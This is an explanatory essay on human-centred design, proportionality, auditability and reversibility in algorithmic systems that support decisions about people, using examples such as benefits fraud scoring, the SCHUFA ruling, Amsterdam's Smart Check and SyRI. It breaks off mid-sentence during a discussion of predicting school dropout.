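# Human-centred design of AI systems that support decisions about people: auditability, reversibility and proportional use

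## Decision-support systems and what human-centred design asks of them

A decision-support system is software that produces a score, flag, ranking, summary or recommendation that a person uses to make a decision about someone else. Benefits offices use such systems to choose which claims to check, immigration authorities use them to sort visa applications, and child protection services use them to judge which reports need a visit first. Employers use them to rank job applicants, and banks use them to decide on loans. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the vendor is the company that builds or supplies it. The reviewer is the official or employee who sees the output and makes or confirms the decision. The person affected is the person the decision is about, who usually doesn't use the software and may not know it exists.

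Such systems are hard to design well because the person who uses them is not the person affected by the result. Human-centred design, the established method for building software around people, is easiest to apply when the user and the person affected are the same, as with a cash machine or a website.

### From data to effect

The deployer starts with data about a person, such as a claim form, a payment history or an entry in a tax register. A model, meaning a statistical procedure fitted to past cases with known outcomes, turns the data into a score. The deployer also sets the threshold score at which the software flags a case. A reviewer looks at the flagged case and decides. As a result, a payment may stop, a visa may not be issued, or a bank may turn down a loan. Any step can go wrong. The address on file may be out of date, the model may have been fitted to data from a different population,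 the threshold may be too low, or the reviewer may be tired.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out the assumption behind credit scoring, which is that when a person shares certain characteristics with a group, the group's past behaviour predicts how that person will behave. A high score therefore reflects how people with similar data turned out. It is not evidence that the claimant misstated anything, though it is easy to mistake it for a finding about the individual.

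In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong through fraud or honest mistakes. Its model flags 5,000 claims, of which 600 are wrong and 4,400 are correct.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 94,600 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The 4,400 are false positives, people the system flags even though they don't have the property it is meant to detect. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 600 out of 5,000, or 12%. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the model flags, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

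If the agency picked 5,000 claims at random, it would expect to find about 50 wrong ones. At 12%, the model finds twelve times as many, so a fraud manager would be glad to have it. But roughly seven in eight flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is misleading here. The model sorts 95,200 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as more than 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

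A lower threshold catches some of the 400 wrong claims the model now misses, but it normally flags more correct claims too. A higher threshold flags fewer claimants but lets more wrong payments through. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but someone at the agency has to decide how many people it may trouble for each wrong payment it finds.

A real agency could not fill in this table from its own files, because its staff investigate only the flagged claims. To estimate the 400 misses, it would also have to check a random sample of the 95,000 unflagged claims.

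### When support turns into decision

An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Formally, the agency does not stop payments this way, because a reviewer must confirm each flag first. Even with the same software, threshold and job descriptions, how much this protects claimants depends on what reviewers do. Reviewers who investigate every flag without error will clear all 4,400 false positives, though these people will still face a delay and some unwelcome questions. If reviewers confirm every flag instead, the same 4,400 people will lose money they are entitled to.

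*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned this difference. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Whether that right covered SCHUFA's scoring depended largely on whether a score alone could be a "decision".

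The CJEU held that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. It was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant, and the bank could not do so because it generally does not have the information. The ruling does not outlaw scoring. As the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains, the regulation prohibits such decisions in principle but allows exceptions, and the German court had to decide whether national law contained a valid one. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly".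 Following it almost always is enough, but it is unclear whether following it 70% of the time would be.

UK law draws a similar line in different words. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, explains in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. In practice, according to lawyers writing for Chambers in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, this means a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

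Organisations seem to be poor judges of whether their tools support decisions or make them. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automation in hiring. According to DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of them believed that their tools only supported decisions, when in practice the tools made the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, so the report cannot give a rate for employers in general, but it does show that the mistake was common even among employers willing to show a regulator what they did.

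A 2026 trade-press article, Chief Talent Officer's *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you*, gives a plausible account of how a tool that supports decisions can come to make them. It places the influence of AI on a scale from assisting (drafting a job advert) through informing and recommending to determining, where the output takes effect unless someone steps in. A screening tool begins by summarising CVs and later ranks them. When there are too many applications to handle, someone sets a cutoff so that recruiters see only the top quarter, and eventually the cutoff triggers rejection emails. Nobody approved the overall change from summarising applications to rejecting them. In the article's opening illustration, a tool removes 450 of 600 applicants from the queue, and a manager conscientiously reviews the other 150, which does nothing for those already removed.

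The benefits agency has the opposite pattern. The software alone settles the 95,000 unflagged claims, in the claimants' favour, and a person reviews the flagged ones. The system's design determines which group gets no human review, and for the people in that group this can matter more than how well the reviewer works.

### The ISO standard

According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), human-centred technology emerged in the 1980s in response to the failures of technology-centred thinking. Its standard reference is ISO 9241-210, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published as part of the series *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) and reviewed and confirmed in 2025. ISO defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge of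 ergonomics and usability.

Designers apply this definition by following six principles. They base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments. They involve users throughout development. They use evaluation from the users' point of view to drive and refine the design. They work iteratively, repeating steps until the result is good enough. They address the whole experience of using the system, not only its ease of use, and they build teams with a range of disciplines and perspectives.

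The work consists of four activities. The first is to study the context of use: who will use the system, for which tasks and in what surroundings. At the benefits agency, a designer might sit with reviewers for a week and learn that they handle flags between phone calls and cannot see why a claim scored high. The second is to turn such observations into requirements, for instance that the screen must show which data led to the flag. The third is to produce designs, beginning with sketches and rough prototypes that are easy to discard. The fourth is to evaluate the designs against the requirements through usability tests, field reports, surveys and, once the system is running, long-term monitoring. The team then returns to an earlier activity to act on what it has learned.

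ISO recommends this iteration because nobody can specify a complex interaction completely at the outset. Many needs emerge only when people react to something they can try. ISO also names a wrong or incomplete understanding of users' needs as a major source of system failure, and a flaw costs much less to fix in a prototype than in a system that already decides about 100,000 claims.

Governments also use the term "human-centred". In *Statement 10*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says public agencies must adopt a human-centred approach to AI. They are to use surveys, interviews and workshops to find out which values, such as autonomy, matter to people, and then translate those values into technical requirements.

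### The user is not the person affected

ISO defines a user as a person who interacts with the system, including people who operate it, use its output or maintain it. The agency's reviewer fits this definition. The claimant is a stakeholder but not a user, since "stakeholder" is a wider category that covers anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system.

ISO chose the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" to signal that the standard also addresses effects on stakeholders who are not users, though it notes that in practice people often treat the two terms as synonyms. It wants designers to consider everyone the system can affect, directly or indirectly. But the principles on involvement and evaluation refer to users, who take part in the design, test the prototypes and give feedback in operation that shapes the next version.

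This emphasis can do serious harm when the decision is about people. ISO measures usability by the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which specified users reach specified goals. Suppose the agency's designers add a single button that confirms a flag and stops the payment. Reviewers clear their queue sooner and report that they like the new screen. The design is now more usable by ISO's measure, but the 4,400 claimants with correct claims are at greater risk of having their payments stopped.

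Ordinary feedback may not expose the problem. A reviewer with a slow screen can complain to the IT department, but a claimant may not know that any software was used. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised this difficulty in its September 2026 report on AI. People who are unaware that AI influenced a decision are missing from user surveys, and Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that they also find it harder to challenge the decision and obtain a remedy.

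The obvious fix is to bring claimants into the design process, which a careful team could do under the current standard, but it is difficult. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people affected by algorithmic decisions need to know, notes that most of them are novices in AI and, citing earlier work, that there are few well-established ways to include lay people in the design of algorithms. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* also objects that the usual methods collect feedback from individuals and often assume that it holds for the larger groups to which they belong. If most of the agency's 4,400 false positives were people who lived in one district or shared one nationality, no single interview would reveal it, so someone would have to count the cases by district and nationality.

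Eugene Yu Ji's philosophical paper *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system and whether that person's judgement stays sound. For Ji, the central issue is whether the person being judged keeps room to understand, question and reshape the judgement. The reviewer's judgement still matters, because a wrongly flagged claimant depends on it. But Ji's argument suggests a broader working definition of human-centred design for these systems than ISO's, as a process that must start from the needs and circumstances of users and others affected, and test each version with both groups.

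### Proportional use, auditability and reversibility

Even with that broader definition, the four activities assume that the project will go ahead. They help a team build a system well, but they do not settle whether the agency should use a model at all, what it should store about each decision, or how it should restore what people lose because of a mistake. Three norms address these questions.

Proportionality requires that a measure serve a legitimate aim, be effective, be no more intrusive than necessary, and impose burdens no greater than its benefits. Proportional use means applying this test to the system to decide whether, and how far, its use is justified. Finding wrong payments is a legitimate aim, and the model does find 600 of them. Whether that justifies 4,400 unfounded flags depends largely on what happens after a flag. The agency may be justified in using the score to send a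 polite letter asking for a payslip, but unjustified in using it to stop someone's rent money immediately.

A system is auditable if someone other than its operator can establish how the system and its individual decisions came about. Suppose an agency stops a payment in March and the claimant appeals in September, after the vendor has updated the model twice. An ombudsman would need to know which version flagged the case, what data it used, and what the reviewer saw and did. If the agency kept only the final decision, the ombudsman could not find this out.

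Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a system's output, the resulting decision and its effects on a person. If an agency stops a claimant's benefit because of a mistaken flag, staff can delete the flag in seconds. Reinstating the payment takes longer, because someone must notice the error, accept it and work out the arrears. Back-payment may also come too late to repair the effects, for example if the claimant has already lost their flat.

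UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's 193 member states adopted by acclamation in November 2021, addresses auditability, reversibility and proportional use. Under paragraph 25, no process in the life of an AI system may exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims. Paragraph 26 applies this to the choice of whether to use AI and which method to use. That choice should be proportional to the aim, respect human rights, suit the context and rest on rigorous science. The paragraph also says that "final human determination should apply" where a decision has an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or may be a matter of life and death. Under paragraph 43, both technical and institutional designs should ensure auditability and traceability, particularly so that people can address conflicts with human rights.

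Reversibility has a different role in this text from auditability and proportional use. UNESCO treats it mainly as a trigger. The harder an effect is to undo, the stronger the claim to a human decision and, under paragraph 40, to a meaningful explanation. These paragraphs do not require designers to make effects easier to undo. Paragraph 38 comes closest, saying that people should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The trigger also has a weakness, because the benefits agency could claim that its reviewers already satisfy paragraph 26 even if they confirmed every flag they saw. States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so a claimant cannot simply enforce it in court.

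No official framework groups the three norms as one set. UNESCO lists proportionality and auditability under separate headings and has no heading for reversibility. Binding instruments such as the EU's AI Act spread related duties even more widely. There is a practical reason to treat the three norms together, because each depends on the others. Suppose the agency discovers that a faulty update caused several hundred of its flags. It can repay those claimants only if its records show who they were, and if it cannot repay them, its reasons for using the model at all look much weaker.

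## Involving officials and affected people before building

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people then know little about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, people and organisations have come to depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change.

This dependence is quite mundane in a decision-support system. Suppose the benefits agency learns two years after launch that its model should never have used claimants' address history. By then the agency has a contract with the vendor, and the staff who used to screen claims by hand have moved to other work. The model's newest training data comes from investigations it triggered. A programmer could drop the variable in an afternoon, but undoing the other changes would take far longer. Some claimants would already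 have gone months without money.

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, trace many failures of public-sector AI to choices made at the start, such as which problem to solve, and doubt that later fixes help much if those choices were wrong. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before it realised that the system had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) describes a trend in EU law towards regulation "by design", which sets requirements early. Examples range from the GDPR's duty to build in data protection to the draft AI Act's rules on testing, documentation and human oversight.

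Some teams learn enough about a planned AI system to stop before they have built anything. A sceptic could still use Collingridge's premise to argue against early consultation, because if nobody knows the effects yet, the people consulted can only guess. There is some evidence for this view. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 publicly documented AI systems that organisations had abandoned, and found that 85% had already been deployed. But these cases came from a database of incidents, which rarely includes projects that end before deployment. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Half of these ended while the team was still defining the problem or collecting data, often for practical reasons such as having no reliable way to label the cases. Twelve projects are too few to show how many bad systems a team could catch early.

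So the dilemma seems real but less strict than it sounds. Caseworkers and claimants can say in advance whether the agency is trying to solve the right problem, whether its records mean what a data scientist thinks they mean, and how a wrong flag would harm a family. They can't predict how a model will score next year's applicants or how carefully reviewers will read their five-hundredth flag, so the agency needs a trial to find out, preferably one small enough to abandon.

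### The benefits agency before it has a model

If the benefits agency has not yet built anything, its designers can follow ISO's four activities in order, starting with the context of use.

A designer who watches caseworkers should look for knowledge that is missing from the database. An experienced caseworker may ignore a mismatch between two addresses because the register always takes a month to record a move. A model fitted to old files could easily treat the same mismatch as a warning sign. The designer should also watch how staff record outcomes. If they enter "incorrect" for both forged payslips and missing signatures, the model will learn to predict a mixture of the two. Kawakami and colleagues note that developers have built social work models whose logic conflicts with how workers are trained and required to decide.

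Interviews with claimants reveal other problems. Someone paid weekly receives four payslips in some months and five in others, so their income seems to jump although their pay hasn't changed. After a few interviews, the agency would know to compare income over a longer period, which might prevent many of the 4,400 false positives. The agency should recruit people whom earlier investigations cleared, probably through an advice charity, since few claimants will speak freely to the department that investigates them. It should also ask them whether they want the system at all. In a study summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, benefit recipients rejected AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

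The next activity turns these findings into requirements, which have to be precise enough to test. "No payment stops before a person has checked" is too vague, because a reviewer who only clicks a button has arguably checked. A better version says that no payment stops until a reviewer has opened the claim, compared the disputed figure with its source and written down a reason. Checking this carefully takes staff time, and it is much better to estimate how much before building the system than to find out from a backlog. If each check takes half an hour, 5,000 flags need 2,500 hours. An agency with only 1,500 hours to spare can check 3,000 flags, so it must raise the threshold, hire people or keep paying claims while they wait for a check.

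Designers then draw mock-ups and test them. They could give ten reviewers 25 old claims each, all presented as flags, with three wrong and 22 correct to match the model's precision of 12%. The reviewers would make 220 judgements on correct claims. If they stopped payment in 44 of them, the error rate would be 20%, or 880 of the agency's 4,400 false positives. If a redesigned screen reduced the 44 to 11, the rate would fall to 5%, or 220 people. These estimates are probably too low, because reviewers in a test know they are being watched and are not interrupted by phone calls. Claimants should also test their side of the system, for instance by reading a draft letter and explaining what they think it asks them to send.

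The agency must eventually decide whether to go ahead, and iterative design makes this harder because there is always another version to try. Kawakami and colleagues observe that teams grow reluctant to consider alternatives once they have invested in an idea, which is a good reason to write down the conditions for stopping before any results come in. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that an AI project for public spaces should not reach the pilot stage if its critical limitations are undocumented, if it makes unacceptable errors for particular groups or areas, or if nobody can audit it independently. Few organisations seem to set such conditions. Most of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to proceed, and five described projects that went ahead although they thought the organisation should have dropped them.

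### Published methods

The best-known method for involving people who never use the software is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects. Designers identify the values at stake for each group, study how people weigh them, and examine how technical choices support or hinder them. At the benefits agency, designers using this method would consider claimants from the start, but it would not settle conflicts between what a fraud manager and a claimant want. Support for the method comes largely from case studies of single projects, so it is hard to tell how often it changes a team's decisions.

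The Situate AI Guidebook deals more directly with whether to build a system. Kawakami and colleagues developed it over eight months with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups, including agency leaders, AI developers and frontline workers. Its 132 discussion questions cover a proposed system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of data and models, and the organisation's ability to govern it. Participants were drawn to questions that bring out disagreement, such as what problem the tool is supposed to solve and what "fair" means to the different people involved. They considered all these topics critical and said that agencies do not currently discuss them deliberately.

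This is decent evidence that the questions make sense to the people who would use them, but not that agencies using the guidebook make better decisions. The participating agencies planned to explore that through pilots.

Most other toolkits start after the decision to build and leave the work to technical staff. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) recommends more help with engaging people from non-technical backgrounds and with persuading an organisation's leaders to allow time for it. Data & Society (2026) offers a toolkit that brings community concerns into the request for information, when an agency asks vendors what they can supply. This is useful for the many agencies that buy their systems, because most of the design is finished before the software arrives.

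### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam followed much of this advice, and it let outsiders check the results. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Their main story, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), explains why the city was so careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. It resigned over the scandal in 2021.

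Until then, Amsterdam's caseworkers had screened each application and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. City documents projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

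The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", whose predictions people can trace to individual factors, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 factors, including assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

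The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. The model therefore looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and to Dutch applicants by the second. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, closing one of these gaps tends to widen the other. The city chose to equalise the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

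In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The members disliked it from the start. According to the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam, they objected to risk factors such as year of birth, to the amount of personal data the city would process to find a small number of irregularities, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. In March 2022 they told the city to stop, pointing out that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and calling the algorithm "disproportionate". The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

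It then ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. To correct the bias against migrants, the team reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose files had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among applicants whose files had not warranted investigation. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

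In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias came back, pointing the other way.

| | More wrong flags, by nationality | More wrong flags, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

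The journalists report that the model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low. More than half of the cases used to train the model had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, since it was measured on the wrongly flagged people among 1,600 applicants.

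The city's research site gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening in the pilot, so there were no caseworker results for the same applications to compare it with.

The project team wanted to keep testing for about another year. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

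Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thinks its careful design was bound to fail. He argues that the city used every recommended tool for responsible AI and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", namely judging what people will do from data about the past. The Pulitzer Center story also gives the opposite view, that the process succeeded because the city tried something new on a small scale, found that it did not work and dropped it before it could harm many people.

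The second reading is right about the pilot, since a trial of 1,600 applications that ends within months is a good response to Collingridge's dilemma. Michigan would have been much better off with one. But the team had treated its bias tests as permission to continue, and those tests did not predict what happened with live applicants. Nor did they address the Participation Council's complaint that the whole project was disproportionate. The city stopped twenty months after the council had asked it to, and partly for political reasons, since Groot Wassink expected justified criticism for continuing with a biased algorithm. Officials with no national scandal to remember might well have granted the extra year.

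Stopping the project did not make the screening fair either. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds this difficult to accept because many of de Zwart's objections also apply to the caseworkers.

### Consultation without power

The Participation Council influenced which variables the model used but not whether the city went ahead. Critics of participatory design regard this as the usual outcome. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses consultation to make a project look legitimate. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), Fernando Delgado and colleagues called for more than a policy of "add diverse stakeholders and stir".

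Both complaints go back to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein counted informing and consulting people as tokenism when they have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) place most participatory AI projects on those two rungs.

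People consulted about a project can arguably influence it without having a veto. On its research site, the city credits the Participation Council with a crucial role, because the council's advice led to the removal of potentially discriminatory variables and the council raised concerns that elected councillors later shared. This is partly true, but the city is describing its own project, and the reweighted model proved biased even without those variables.

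A better reply is to question whether affected people should have a veto at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved Smart Check. If he was right, a veto would have let 15 unelected people stop the project, even though taxpayers and future applicants also have a stake in how the city checks claims. On this view, an elected body should decide. But Amsterdam's elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development, and one of its members, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that councillors were being informed instead of asked. Neither the people affected nor their elected representatives had a say early on, when stopping would have cost the least.

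Recent work has done more to add methods for participation than to give participants authority. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) argues that participatory methods for AI need a more robust formulation, particularly in the public sector, where standards are higher. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC OTI Guidance AI Public Participation and Engagement* gives city agencies preliminary advice on involving the public. A new Dutch handbook, presented in the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Deciding together on AI in the city with a new handbook*, contains fifty practical methods. *The urban right to AI* goes further and proposes letting a deliberative group recommend that a city suspend, narrow or roll back a pilot. The group could still only make recommendations, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did before the city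 discontinued it in 2024.

Affected people can be given more power than an advisory role without being given a veto. The benefits agency could let a panel of claimants set one of the conditions for stopping the pilot, such as the maximum number of people who may wrongly lose a payment. To continue past that limit, the agency's director would have to publish the reasons and put the decision to elected politicians while the old screening process was still running.

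## Deciding whether the use is proportionate

Amsterdam's Participation Council called Smart Check "disproportionate", a word with a fairly exact meaning in court. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if a law allows the interference and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as the country's economic well-being. Judges usually split the second condition into the four steps of the proportionality test, all of which a measure must pass: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and fair balance.

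An agency can put the same questions to itself before it signs a contract, provided it also decides what would count as an answer.

| Step | Question for the benefits agency | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | What exactly is the model for? | A written purpose and an estimate of the loss from wrong payments |
| Suitability | Does it find more wrong claims than the agency finds now? | A trial against the current method as well as against random checks |
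| Necessity | Would a gentler measure do nearly as well? | Trials of clearer forms, more staff or a simple rule |
| Fair balance | Are the gains worth what claimants lose? | Money saved, set against delays, stopped payments and distress, by group |

### The four steps at the benefits agency

The wording of the aim affects the later assessment of whether the use is proportionate. If the agency writes "to recover overpayments", a model fitted only to overpayments serves the aim completely. If it writes "to pay people the right amount", the same model serves only half of the aim, because it does not identify claimants who receive too little.

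The model's suitability depends on how much it improves on the agency's previous way of choosing claims, which presumably wasn't random. The model finds 600 wrong claims, and random checks would find about 50. But if experienced caseworkers picked 5,000 claims and found 400 wrong ones, the model adds 200, not 550. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that many automated decision systems are built to solve prediction problems, so the evidence an agency is most likely to have is an accuracy figure. It would learn more from a trial in which the model and the caseworkers each choose claims from the same pool, and the investigators don't know who chose which.

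Necessity takes the most work to assess, because the agency has to test alternatives it may not want. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 wrong claims come from one confusing question about irregular income, and a new form prevents them all. That is two-thirds as many as the model finds, and nobody has to be investigated. The new form also makes the model less useful. If the model still flags 5,000 claims and catches 60% of the remaining 600 errors, it finds 360. Its precision drops from 12% to about 7%, and false positives rise to 4,640.

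Extra caseworkers could also help, depending on what they do. Spending two more minutes on each of the 100,000 claims at intake would take about 3,300 hours, compared with the 2,500 hours needed to check the model's flags. The agency won't know how many errors this would catch until it tries it on a few thousand claims. If the same staff spent those 3,300 hours on random checks instead, they would check 6,600 claims and find only about 66 wrong ones, so in this example more random checking can't replace the model. A better form and a closer look at intake might replace much of it, so the agency should try them first and judge the model on the errors that remain.

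The fair balance is harder to put into numbers. The model exposes 4,400 people with correct claims to investigation, about 550 fewer than the 4,950 or so whom 5,000 random checks would expose. The stronger objection is about which people the model exposes. Random checks give every claimant a one in twenty chance each year, so nobody has reason to feel singled out, whereas the model may select a cleaner with irregular hours every year.

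How the agency responds to a flag matters just as much. If it suspends payments of €250 a week for four weeks while it checks, it withholds €4.4 million from people who are entitled to it. It withholds nothing if it keeps paying while it asks for a payslip. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes extreme cases in which people flagged by risk profiling suffer severe psychological distress and false accusations of fraud that can lead to eviction or even prison.

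### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and certain other bodies could ask the minister of social affairs to link their files and run the combined data through a risk model. The model assigned points for each risk indicator, with more points for improbable ones. Analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed everyone above a cut-off score as a potential hit, and the minister issued a "risk report" on people who seemed worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the government did not automatically tell the person about it.

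In a case brought by a coalition of civil society groups, The Hague District Court found that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8, although the state easily passed the first three steps (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Both sides accepted that the aim was legitimate. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. They argued that SyRI projects had produced nothing, but the court said the case law did not require the state to establish the system's actual effectiveness beforehand. The claimants also proposed stricter checks when people apply as a less intrusive alternative, but the court said they had not supplied enough facts to show that this would serve the purpose.

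The state lost because the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The law listed 17 categories of data, so broad that the court found it hard to imagine any personal data they would exclude. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary for a project, and no independent party reviewed the combined files in advance. The committee that advised on projects consisted of bodies with an interest in fighting fraud, and the minister could ignore its advice.

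The state made all of this worse by refusing to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It assured the court that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but the court said it had no way to check this. The secrecy also meant that people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and that nobody outside could tell whether the model singled out people with low incomes or an immigration background. That risk was real, since the state had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts. The court found that the law gave it no way to judge whether the safeguards against discrimination were good enough, and it counted this against the state, though it did not find that SyRI discriminated.

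The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Hague District Court said that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8, and it distinguished this case from earlier ones in which authorities had exchanged limited data and justified their profiles by objective criteria. It did not rule out a secret model if other legal safeguards made up for the secrecy, and it declined to order the state to publish the models. Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that the judgment is final because the government did not appeal.

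### Cases since SyRI

Five years later, the Dutch government conceded in written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025) that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled.

A French case could clarify the rules on proportionate use. Cnaf, the national family benefits agency, uses a risk score to choose which households to check, and a coalition has asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to rule against the score. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) reports that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 recognised that the score has discriminatory effects. The coalition wants the judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would apply across Europe. Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation, expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

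As in the SyRI case, the two sides also disagree over secrecy. Cnaf published the source code of a new version on 15 January 2026. Five days later, according to a pleading by La Quadrature du Net (2026), Cnaf still argued in court that the current version's code should stay secret. Cnaf (2026) points to a new model in use since the start of the year and an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit recipients. Both sides have a lot at stake. Cnaf's April 2026 press file lists 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million in detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024.

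A South African ruling on automated eligibility checks bears on suitability, although such checks are simpler than risk scores. The government moved applications for a hardship grant online and had software verify applicants' income against bank accounts and state databases. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. In January 2025 the High Court declared the rules authorising these checks unconstitutional, and the government has appealed. Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* that the process shut out the people it was supposed to support.

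### When prediction is worth its cost

A model can be lawful and still be a poor way to spend public money. More than half of US public schools use software that predicts which pupils may drop out, so that counsellors can concentrate on them. A school with money to spare could improve the software, or it could hire another counsellor. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares such choices with the *prediction-access ratio*:

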